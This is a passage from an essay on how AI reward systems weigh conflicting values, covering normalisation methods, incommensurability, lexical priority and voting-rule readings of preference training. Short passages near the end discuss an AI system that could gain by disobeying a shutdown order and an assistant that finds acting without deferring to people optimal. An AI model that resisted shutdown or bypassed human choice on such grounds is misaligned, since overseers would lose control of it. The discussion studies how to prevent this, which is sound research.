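Variance voting failed badly in another experiment, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people. Both theories rank it last by a wide margin, so adding it should make no difference. The table shows the scores with five people on the main track, along with standard deviations for this single situation.

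| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday | Standard deviation without doomsday | Standard deviation with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 | 2 | 140 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Without doomsday, utilitarianism favours switching by 4/2 = 2 standard deviations, and deontology favours doing nothing by 1/0.5 = 2. Switching therefore wins if the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With doomsday, the gaps shrink to 4/140 = 0.029 and 1/4.5 = 0.22. Switching now wins only if

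C × 0.029 > (1 − C) × 0.22

which requires a credence of about 0.89. Most of the utilitarian theory's influence goes into opposing something that was never going to happen. Equal range has the same problem, with a threshold of 0.88.

Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the program meets, so their thresholds differ from these. In their experiment, adding the doomsday option also changed the decision from switching to doing nothing in many cases. One could delete any option that every theory rejects, but they point out that a third theory that favours doomsday would bring that option back into the calculation, however little credence the theory had.

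Nash voting did not have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman relate the trade-off to a theorem by economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that no voting system of this kind can have every desirable property. A real robot could do something catastrophic at almost any moment, so whoever lists its options has to decide which catastrophes to include, and that decision can determine whether the robot lies to a patient.

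### Other ways to combine theories

Later researchers have mostly proposed different ways of combining theories. Szabo and colleagues argue that we can't simply normalise away large differences in scale, because some of them are intended. A ban on torture, for example, is supposed to outweigh almost anything else. They keep the original scores and replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to extremes, such as the median weighted by credence. They prove that the median prevents fanaticism, and their firefighting robot goes to the room that may contain four people when it uses this method. But with only two theories, the median is just the score from the theory with more credence, so the stakes don't affect the result, as was the case with Nash voting.

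Other researchers question whether the theories have magnitudes to normalise. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that "good" and "bad" come in degrees, whereas "right" and "wrong" do not. A theory about right and wrong may still involve reasons of different strengths, but its verdicts alone don't supply a scale. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines AI models that each represent a moral theory. For theories that only rank actions, it uses only the order of a model's outputs, because the outputs are probabilities, not degrees of choiceworthiness.

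In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that credences in moral theories should depend on the situation. A robot with little time to think may predict distant consequences badly, so it should give less credence to utilitarianism when assessing an action whose value depends on them. One theory can therefore have different credences for different actions in the same decision.

Szabo and Modgil prove that if the robot's credences in the theories differ between actions, it may choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose actions X and Y score 10 and 9 under one theory, and 2 and 1 under another. If the robot's credences in the two theories are 10% and 90% for X but 50% each for Y, then X's expected score is 2.8 and Y's is 5, so the robot chooses Y. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups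 are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a flaw. But the result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 9 from both of the first theory's scores doesn't change how that theory ranks the actions, but it changes the expected scores to 1.9 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the robot chooses X.

### An average needs a unit first

The same problem arises when someone accepts a single moral theory but is unsure about one of its exchange rates. Suppose it is equally likely that a chicken's welfare range, the distance between its worst and best possible welfare, is 1/100 of a human's or equal to a human's. In human units, the average is

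(0.01 + 1) / 2 = 0.505

so a chicken counts for about half a human. But we could use chicken units instead. A human is then worth either 100 chickens or 1, which averages 50.5, so a chicken counts for 1/50.5, or about 0.02 of a human. If we could help either one human or ten chickens to the same degree relative to their range, we should help the chickens on the first calculation and the human on the second.

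This is called the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about whether to swap one envelope of money for another. Measuring in human units fixes the importance of a human across both cases, so the case in which chickens matter a lot dominates the average. Measuring in chicken units fixes the importance of a chicken instead, so the case in which humans matter a hundred times as much dominates.

The care robot faces the same problem if an injury is equally likely to be 5 or 50 times as bad as a lie. Measured in lies, an injury is on average as bad as 27.5 lies, so the robot should tell ten lies to prevent one injury. With the same probabilities but measured in injuries, a lie is on average as bad as 0.11 injuries. Ten lies are then as bad as 1.1 injuries, so the robot should tell the truth.

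One reply is that we should measure animal welfare in human units, because we know what suffering is from our own experience. On this view, how much of the same thing chickens have is a fact we are unsure about, and learning more about chickens doesn't change the value of human suffering. That seems plausible to me for comparisons between species, but it doesn't help us compare different kinds of human good. If an unpleasant experience is equally likely to matter twice as much as an unfulfilled wish or half as much, then whichever one we use as the unit, the other is on average 1.25 times as important. Here we have no equally good reason to prefer either unit.

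We could instead use the geometric mean, which makes a chicken worth 0.1 of a human in either unit. However, the geometric mean is not an expected value, and it gives chickens no weight if there is any chance that they don't matter.

### Normalising rewards in practice

Developers who train language models on several rewards already use rules like these, usually to make training work better. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained with rewards for correctness, usefulness, clinical standards, user feedback and formatting. Some rewards are discrete checks and others are continuous scores from reward models. Xu and colleagues normalise them so that no single reward dominates training the way readability did in the Japanese translation experiment.

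In January 2026, NVIDIA researchers published *GDPO*, a method that normalises the rewards separately before adding them. This preserves the difference between meeting one criterion and meeting two. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also preserve it when there are only two answers, but *GDPO* finds that this recovers only a few of the lost distinctions when there are more answers or rewards.

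The new method worked better than standard GRPO in the paper's experiments. In one, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs, *GDPO* reached higher scores on both. GRPO without the division did as well on correctness but failed to learn the format. Another experiment rewarded models for solving maths problems and for keeping answers short. Under GRPO, the correctness score started to fall after about 400 steps, while under *GDPO* it kept improving. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for one model and 2.3% higher for another, and more answers stayed within the length limit.

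These results are good evidence that separate normalisation makes training more effective, but much weaker evidence that it sets the right exchange rate. The rate it sets depends on how often the model happens to meet each criterion. Suppose the care robot's model writes four answers to a frightened patient. One is honest but unsafe, two are safe but dishonest, and one is neither honest nor safe. Adding the rewards treats the first three answers equally. Separate normalisation gives the honest answer a signal of 0.63 and each safe answer 0.37. If two answers had been honest and one safe, the safe answer would have got the stronger signal. Rarity might show what the model still needs to learn, but it has nothing to do with how bad lies and injuries are.

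*GDPO* normalises within each prompt, so it treats every prompt as having equal stakes. A later step rescales whole batches of answers but doesn't undo this. Xu and colleagues normalise each reward using fixed reference statistics, which is closer to the broad version of the rule. They then adjust the weights during training according to the task's difficulty and risk and how much the rewards overlap, so the exchange rate between, for example, correctness and usefulness keeps changing.

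Developers can also set weights by hand after normalising. *GDPO* reports that this often fails when one reward is much easier to earn, because the model concentrates on the easy reward even if its weight is low. Giving the easy reward only when the answer had reached a certain score on the harder one worked better. This replaces an exchange rate between the two rewards with a condition. A care robot, for example, might get credit for a soothing tone only if what it said was true, so a more soothing tone could not make up for a false statement.

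### Equal influence and importance

The main objection to all these rules is that equal influence is a convention about fairness between scales, not a measure of how much anything matters. One of the care robot's two reward models makes a lie 4% as bad as a fracture, and the other makes it 40% as bad. With equal range, both models make a lie exactly as bad as a fracture, because each is the worst outcome on its scale. Equal variance, applied to the three outcomes listed for each value, makes a lie about 10% worse than a fracture, which is far from the exchange rate in either original model.

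The rules can also respond wrongly to new dangers. In a ward where the worst possible injury is a bruise, the equal-range rule makes a bruise as bad as a lie. If the robot moves to a ward where fractures are possible, a bruise becomes a tenth as bad as a lie, although nothing about bruises or lies has changed.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a similar objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should presumably represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether equal influence bears on how theories really compare. But they think it is a good principle for avoiding fanaticism, or for making decisions when no true comparison exists.

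This defence is fairly convincing for moral theories, because our credences already express how seriously we take each one, and it would be strange if a theory we almost entirely reject determined all our decisions. It is much less convincing for values such as honesty and safety. Someone can be certain that both matter and still think one matters far more, so there is no reason to start from equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, however, more speculatively, that governments could use their method to give wellbeing and the environment equal consideration when the two have no common unit.

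Normalisation is still useful if one reward runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1 merely because different engineers wrote them. It removes that difference and makes the weights easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose them. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a common scale may be difficult but not impossible to find. They propose asking experts for scores, or asking them what to do in particular situations and inferring the scale from their answers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that the right method depends on whether the theories only rank options, also measure how much better one option is than another, or do so in units we can compare. On that view, normalising is a fallback for theories that measure these differences in units we don't know how to convert.

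## The view that some values share no scale

Prices, gambles and normalising rules all produce an exchange rate between values such as honesty and safety. Some philosophers think that certain pairs of values have no correct exchange rate. On this view, if a robot uses a single number to weigh ten lies against one injury, that number is made up, however carefully its developers chose it.

### Values without a common unit

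The idea of incommensurability comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. We can still compare the two lengths, since the diagonal is longer.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends a similar distinction between incommensurable values, which lack only a common unit, and incomparable options, which we can't rank at all. People may still be able to rank incommensurable values or even give a rough exchange rate, such as one injury being as bad as somewhere between 5 and 50 lies.

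Philosophers often trace the modern debate to Isaiah Berlin, but they disagree about what he meant. Chang reads him as saying that we can't fully achieve some values together, as when a punishment would be just but not merciful. This is compatible with an exact exchange rate between the two values. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) takes Berlin to mean that no common measure exists.

Joseph Raz gave a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship. Chang replies that people who would never sell a friendship would happily pay for one if they could, whereas incomparability should apply equally to buying and selling. They may value friendship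 far more than money. If so, an annotator who refuses to put a price on a serious harm may have a definite ranking that a price can't express.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz also imagines someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career, perhaps a small pay rise, would make it better than the musical one. Many people don't think it would, so they can't have considered the careers equal.

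Writing A for the legal career, A+ for the improved one and B for the musical one, the argument is:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts 3. So A and B are not equally good.

Philosophers often call this a hard choice, even when little is at stake. No single utility function can represent it, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If a reward model scores both careers at 7, an improvement worth 0.01 to the legal career makes it rank higher.

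There are at least four explanations of what is going on:

| Explanation | How the careers compare | Is there a correct exchange rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we don't know which | Possibly, but we don't know it |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that one is better | Several are acceptable, and none is definitely correct |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | No precise one |
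| Incomparability | No ranking or other positive comparison holds | No |

Vague words like "bald" have borderline cases that counting hairs would not settle. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the small improvement argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability altogether, but his argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

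Chang argues for parity by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo wouldn't clearly be more creative than Mozart. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks such a small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so we can work back up the series and conclude that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

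The reasoning resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the reasoning relies on vagueness in "is comparable with", just as the puzzle relies on vagueness in "heap". This objection seems strong because many small steps can add up to a difference that no single step makes.

When two values are hard to compare, it matters more to an AI designer whether the cause is ignorance than whether it is vagueness, parity or incomparability. More data could remove ignorance, but it would not reveal a precise exchange rate between the values if the cause is one of the other three.

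### Why maximising hides hard choices

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed to find the best option can't recognise hard choices. Many such agents combine several objectives into one number. The planning software in a self-driving car, for instance, typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably. For any two routes, either one scores better or they tie exactly.

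Other systems keep the objectives separate and use Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Wang describes a study of American liver transplants that used this method to compare hundreds of allocation policies. The researchers left policymakers to choose among the policies that remained, which made different trade-offs between deaths, regional fairness and transport distance.

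Pareto optimisation avoids a false exchange rate between values, but it also fails to settle easy choices. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, since each is better in some respect, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Pareto optimisation can't distinguish it from a hard choice between two careers, or from a tie.

A related problem is that preference data don't show how someone made a choice. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only by thinking it over. Developers could add an "incomparable" button, but Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty.

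However, a pattern of choices can reveal more than a single choice can. Suppose graders choose a truthful answer over an evasive one 50% of the time, and an improved truthful answer over the original 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that the improved answer will beat the evasive one 99% of the time. If it wins only 55% of the time, the model can't fit all three results with one score per answer. This wouldn't prove that the answers are incomparable, since graders may be less noisy when two answers are nearly identical. But developers would still have reason not to trust the magnitudes of the learned scores.

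### Are any weights correct?

Spizzirri makes the stronger claim that no weights are correct, because some values have no common measure. If so, more data or better algorithms would not help. Replacing the weights with written principles would not help either, because a principle such as "be helpful and harmless" includes two values but no rule for what to do when they conflict.

Even if no precise weights are correct, some are clearly wrong. A weighting that makes one lie worse than a thousand fractures is absurd on almost any view. In Wang's more careful version of the view, experts could agree with complete certainty that several precise weightings are permissible and that none is uniquely correct. Data on people's judgements could still help to rule weightings out.

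In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley uses results from population ethics to argue against a single, certain utility function. One result, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible judgements form a cycle. The cycle starts with 1,000 people who each have a very high welfare of 100.

1. Raise their welfare to 101 and add a huge number of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are good, so the result is at least as good.
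2. Now give everyone a welfare of 2. If there are enough new people, this more equal population is at least as good as the previous one.
3. Raise everyone's welfare to 3. This is better still.
4. However, the original 1,000 very happy people are at least as good as any number of people with a welfare of only 3.

The judgements in steps 1 to 3 imply that the final population is better than the original, but the judgement in step 4 is that it isn't. Any complete, consistent ranking must therefore violate at least one of the four judgements. Eckersley points out that learning the ranking from people doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers will contain the same conflict.

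Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open. At least two of the four must be open, because if only one were, the other three, taken in order, would settle it. Alternatively, a system could assign probabilities to different rankings. Since every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has a 25% or greater probability of being violated.

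Some philosophers instead reject one of the judgements, step 4, and accept that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system when people disagree so much. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the populations are incommensurable, because one of the four judgements might be false. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang offers parity as another solution, which keeps the plausible idea that a large gain in numbers can compensate for a small loss in quality.

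### Using several utility functions

A ranking with gaps is called a partial order. One way to construct one is to take several utility functions and rank one option above another only when it scores higher on all of them.

Suppose every exchange rate between 5 and 50 lies to an injury is permissible. Three lies are less bad than an injury at every rate, so the care robot should tell three lies to prevent one. A hundred lies are worse than an injury at every rate. Ten lies are worse at a rate of 5 but less bad at a rate of 50, so the robot cannot rank ten lies against an injury. It cannot rank nine lies against an injury either, even though nine are better than ten at every rate. The set of utilities therefore reproduces the small-improvement pattern.

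Giving each option its own range of values doesn't work as well. Ten lies would be as bad as 0.2 to 2 injuries, and nine lies as bad as 0.18 to 1.8. These ranges overlap, so they don't show that nine lies are better than ten. *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that intervals can't represent parity, although Rabinowicz notes that lists of numbers might still represent hard choices.

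Wang suggests building an agent from several reward models with slightly different weights, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of a hard choice. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury in which each member has one permissible ranking. Wang does not test the proposal.

This method has an advantage over minimising the worst-case loss, whose answer can change if someone multiplies one reward model's numbers by ten. Unanimity depends only on how each model ranks the options, so the units don't matter. Somebody still has to choose the range of weights. If the range is too narrow, the robot will make some trade-offs it should leave open, and if it is too wide, the robot will often be undecided for no good reason.

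There is also more than one way to choose with several utilities, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain. Suppose the robot's options have these scores:

| | Truth | Evasive answer | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Safety | −10 | −6 | 0 |

A Pareto rule keeps all three options, because none beats another on both values. A rule that keeps only options that score best on at least one utility rejects the evasive answer. Both rules avoid an exchange rate, but only the Pareto rule can accept a compromise.

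Benavoli and colleagues also show that a system can learn several utilities if people may select more than one option. In a simulated example with 100 choices, their method recovered how each of two hidden utilities ranked the options, but not the utilities' numerical values.

### What happens when people have to rank everything

Annotators usually have to pick one answer even when they find two answers incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this forced choice can make a perfectly consistent person look unreliable, and that an AI assistant may then have no reason to consult that person.

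In their model, a person has two utilities, such as honesty and safety. When forced to choose, the person adds them up using a weight that varies somewhat from one choice to the next. Writing Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the advantages of x over y on the two utilities, and t for the average weight on the first,

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (t·Δ₁ + (1 − t)·Δ₂) / (τ·|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability on the bell curve, and τ measures how much the weight varies.

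Take t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. If the truth is 4 better than a lie on honesty and 3 worse on safety, its average advantage is 0.5, and the person chooses it about 76% of the time. In a second pair, one answer is 0.6 better on honesty and 0.4 better on safety. Its average advantage is also 0.5, but the person chooses it almost every time. A reward model that assumes equal noise would learn a much larger difference for the second pair, because the values conflict only in the first.

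Suppose an assistant can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide. It is certain that the truth is better by 0.5 and regards the person's other choices as mistakes. If it defers, it expects the person to choose wrongly 24% of the time, losing 0.12 on average, so by its own calculation it does better to act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never optimal for any assistant that is certain of a person's utility but thinks the person makes mistakes.

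If the person may call options incomparable and the assistant keeps the two utilities separate, no other action is better than deferring on both utilities, as long as the person is consistent. This guarantee is limited, because acting alone may not be worse than deferring either. If the person does make mistakes, an assistant that is certain about what people want still has a reason not to defer. Letting the person leave options unranked removes one false sign that they are unreliable, but the assistant also needs to be uncertain about what people want.

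### Lexical priority

Some people who reject exchange rates still think the options can be compared. They think one value has lexical priority, so that other values only break ties. The "priceless" things worth more than any number of A boxes have this kind of priority.

Such a ranking can be complete. Mathematicians call its utilities non-Archimedean because no number of small amounts adds up to the large one. A more moderate version applies only above a threshold. In one of Chang's examples, a large amount of chocolate might outweigh a trivial loss of movement in a toe, but no amount would outweigh the loss of a leg.

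Benavoli and colleagues recommend lexical priority for instructions to shut down, which ranks obedience first and the AI system's task second. A large bonus for obeying would work only if it exceeded everything the system could gain by disobeying. If the system can take on an unlimited number of tasks and their total value has no upper bound, no finite bonus is large enough in every case. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so good and bad ways of doing the task would score the same. Lexical priority avoids both problems.

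Some utilitarians give lexical priority to extreme suffering, which means they hold that no amount of happiness can offset suffering such as years of torture. They can still add up welfare, because they can represent each life's welfare as a list of numbers instead of a single number and add the lists entry by entry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't refute this view, because the theorem assumes continuity, which lexical priority violates.

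The main support for this view is a thought experiment in which you will live through every life in the world and know exactly how each one feels. Would you accept 70 years of the worst possible torture in return for any amount of happiness? Some people are confident they would refuse. But someone who is equally confident in refusing a thousand years of bliss and 10¹⁰⁰ years of it may not be responding to the amounts at all. Their refusal can't show whether the compensation needed is infinite or just enormous.

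Small differences in suffering also pose a problem for this view. If some suffering is just bad enough that nothing can offset it, then preventing a barely noticeable increase to that level would matter more than any benefit to any number of people. Defenders can reply that there is no sudden jump, because the happiness needed to offset suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. Even so, preventing a tiny increase near the threshold would outweigh vast benefits, unless a small physical change at that point makes the experience feel much worse. Defenders would need separate evidence that pain works this way.

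### An agent still has to act

A robot with no ranking between telling the truth and lying must still do something, even if it only stays silent. Spizzirri argues that this brings the original problem back, because the robot has to use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which isn't practical.

One reply is that a choice can be justified without being best. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which requires an option at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, which requires only that no alternative be better. By the second standard, either career is a reasonable choice. A robot could pick at random among the options that have no better alternative, and it would still never tell a hundred lies to prevent one injury.

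Asking a person is better when there is time, but Wang points out that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be dangerous. Eckersley also suggests searching for another option that is clearly better. An agent might resolve a hard choice by reconsidering its priorities, as people sometimes do, but Wang warns that an AI that can change its own objectives may be harder to control.

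Spizzirri is right that the robot's behaviour can resemble an exchange rate. If it always tells the truth when ten lies would prevent an injury, an observer could infer that it treats an injury as less bad than ten lies. But developers can treat this as a policy they may revise, without training the robot to regard it as the correct value of an injury.

The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced a further puzzle about risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide someone's career. Under plan X, heads means law and tails means music, with a small bonus either way. Under plan Y, heads means music and tails means law, with no bonus. X offers the same chance of each career plus a bonus, so it seems better. Yet however the coin lands, the career under X, even with the bonus, is not better than the career under Y. If a set of utility functions represents the agent's values, every function in the set assigns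 X a higher expected utility, so the agent should choose X.

### Losing money through a series of trades

Someone with gaps in their preferences might make a series of reasonable choices and end up worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person chooses a musical career, swaps it for a legal one, and then swaps that for a musical career slightly worse than the first. Neither new career is worse than the one it replaces. The person then pays to return to the original musical career, and so ends up where they started but with less money.

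People may have good reasons not to switch like this, since a successful career takes commitment. Chang argues that we can create such reasons by committing to one of two options on a par. Broome suggests that choosing law over music also means choosing it over any worse musical career, so a person who hasn't changed their mind should not later accept one.

An AI agent could follow a simpler rule and give up what it has only if every utility function favours the swap. It would then refuse the first trade. But this rule can make it miss improvements. Suppose one trade gains 4 on honesty and loses 3 on safety, and another gains 4 on safety and loses 3 on honesty. The agent might refuse each trade, although together they gain 1 on both values. To avoid this, it has to consider the trades together or remember what it has already turned down.

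Complete and consistent preferences protect an agent from this kind of exploitation. But they protect it just as well if its exchange rate is badly wrong, so the argument doesn't support any particular rate. Lexical preferences can also be complete and consistent, so they can give the same protection.

### When tiny risks decide everything

Lexical priority has a different weakness. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must put "do not kill" above all other goals. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to get a coffee.

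A care robot could cause a fatal fall by lifting a patient, or a fatal blood clot by leaving them in bed. If avoiding death has lexical priority, the robot must choose the option with the smaller risk of death, even if the difference is one in a trillion. Honesty, comfort and dignity would matter only if the risks were exactly equal, which would almost never happen.

Some people who give extreme suffering lexical priority accept this consequence. They argue that small risks lead to real suffering when enough people face them. If ten billion people each face a one-in-ten-billion risk of torture, we should expect about one of them to be tortured. But this shows only that small risks matter, which ordinary expected utility already implies.

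One could instead tell the robot to ignore risks below, say, one in a million. Yet if it takes a million independent risks just below that cutoff, the chance of at least one death is about 63%. The cutoff is also another number that somebody has to choose, and it determines when safety stops taking priority over everything else.

Benavoli and colleagues think lexical priority is easier to apply to shutdown instructions, because what counts as obeying is relatively clear. The shutdown must still be safe. An aircraft's autopilot can put obedience first if a qualified pilot is ready to take over, and a care robot would need a safe way to stop while holding a patient.

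## The view that rankings are enough

Researchers who ask for prices, normalise scales or reject exchange rates all have to take some position on how much each value matters. Others would avoid the question by collecting only judgements about which of two answers is better and combining them with a well-chosen rule, as an election combines votes.

Rankings are easier to give than magnitudes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally. A nurse who does not know how many lies are as bad as an injury may still see at once which of two answers to a frightened patient is better.

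Rankings also leave less room for exaggeration, because a person who only picks the better answer doesn't say how much better it is. When people put a price on improvements, someone who wants more influence over a model can say that an improvement is worth $1,000 instead of $10. If training uses the raw prices, their opinion counts a hundred times as much.

For many economists, though, the main attraction is that nobody has to judge whether one person cares more than another.

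### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose you can't use your ticket to a Mozart concert and want to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that you can't find out which friend that is, because nobody can observe another person's mind. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", he wrote. Kenneth Arrow built his theory of collective choice on the same view in 1951.

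The ticket example comes from *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) by the economist Harsanyi, who disagreed with Robbins. Harsanyi distinguishes comparisons of utility levels, such as whether Ann is better off than Ben, from comparisons of utility differences, such as whether Ann would gain more from the concert than Ben would. Adding up people's utilities requires only comparisons of differences.

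Someone who thinks people have only rankings has to reject comparisons of differences. Suppose Ann would gain more from a concert than Ben would from a film, and Ben would gain more from the film than Ann would from a book. Then Ann would gain more from the concert than from the book, so her values have magnitudes as well as an order.

Harsanyi replied to Robbins that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect these causes to utility in everyone. We know little about those laws, so our judgements will often be mistaken, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but they can still be meaningful.

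List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, takes a position between the two. List accepts that no evidence about behaviour can settle how Ann's unit compares in size with Ben's, but argues that a convention can, just as conventions settle how we translate a foreign language. For example, we could assume that some observable sign of pleasure always indicates the same utility. Another convention sets everyone's best option to 1 and their worst to 0, which is the equal-range rule applied to people.

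If we refuse all comparisons of utility between people, we are subject to Arrow's theorem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: the rule must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person decide everything. The theorem no longer applies if we can make such comparisons, and Blackorby and Bossert consider this kind of richer information the most promising way to escape it.

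### Standard training as a voting rule

Standard reward modelling already combines people's rankings by a voting rule, although developers rarely describe it that way. Suppose we know how often people choose each answer to a prompt over each other answer, and the reward model can give every answer any score. Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards then put the answers in order of their average share of wins:

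Borda score of y = average of P(y over y′) across the answers y′ that people compare with y

This is the Borda rule, named after an 18th-century French mathematician. The proof is that training stops adjusting an answer's reward when the share of comparisons the model predicts it will win equals the share it does win. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so the answers with more wins end up with higher rewards.

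*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can overrule a majority. Five people rank three colours from best to worst. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Red gets the highest reward, even though three of the five people like blue best.

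Red wins because the Borda rule in effect treats places in a ranking as a measure of intensity. The two people who prefer red also put green above blue, and the rule counts this as a stronger objection to blue, although neither said how strong their preferences were. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The Borda rule therefore uses its own scale, which depends on which answers are available.

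The answers available from a language model depend largely on chance in sampling, since a model often writes the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. Developers then have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

People can also exaggerate under this rule. If the three people who like blue best falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's wins fall from 7 to 4, green's rise to 5, and blue comes first with 6.

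Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. The rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win. In the example, blue wins both of its votes and comes first. However, a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% majority under this rule.

A real reward model can depart from these voting rules, because it computes every score from the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model that scores answers by adding up their weighted features can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees which is better.

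### Nash learning from human feedback

Majorities can also be inconsistent. Suppose the care robot's patients fall into three groups of equal size:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Truth | Evasive answer | Lie |
| Group 2 | Evasive answer | Lie | Truth |
| Group 3 | Lie | Truth | Evasive answer |

Two thirds of the patients prefer the truth to an evasive answer, two thirds prefer an evasive answer to a lie, and two thirds prefer a lie to the truth. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities. Standard training would give the three answers nearly equal rewards, and small chance differences in training would determine which one got the highest.

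Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without scores. It treats training as a game between two models. Both answer the same prompt, a person picks the better answer, and each model tries to win as often as possible. Writing π for one model's policy and π′ for its opponent's, training looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

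choose π to maximise the lowest value, over all π′, of P(π over π′)

A robot that always told the truth would lose two thirds of the time to one that always lied. If a robot gives each of the three answers a third of the time, every opponent wins exactly half the time. No policy can guarantee a better result, since the opponent could copy it.

For a single prompt, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which dates from 1965 according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). The rule gives each option a probability instead of choosing a single winner. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1, so in the colour example the rule always picks blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to probabilities.

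Real language models have too many possible answers to list, so developers can't solve the game directly. They instead train a model against earlier versions of itself, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

A robot that decides at random whether to lie may strike patients as worse than one that follows any consistent policy. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes the voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover, who thought only evidence could show whether people would accept a rule that relies so heavily on chance. The rule also takes almost no account of how strongly people hold their preferences. If 51% of patients prefer an evasive answer to the truth because it is slightly more soothing, and the other 49% would feel deeply betrayed by it, the robot always gives the evasive answer.

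### How much a ranking can lose

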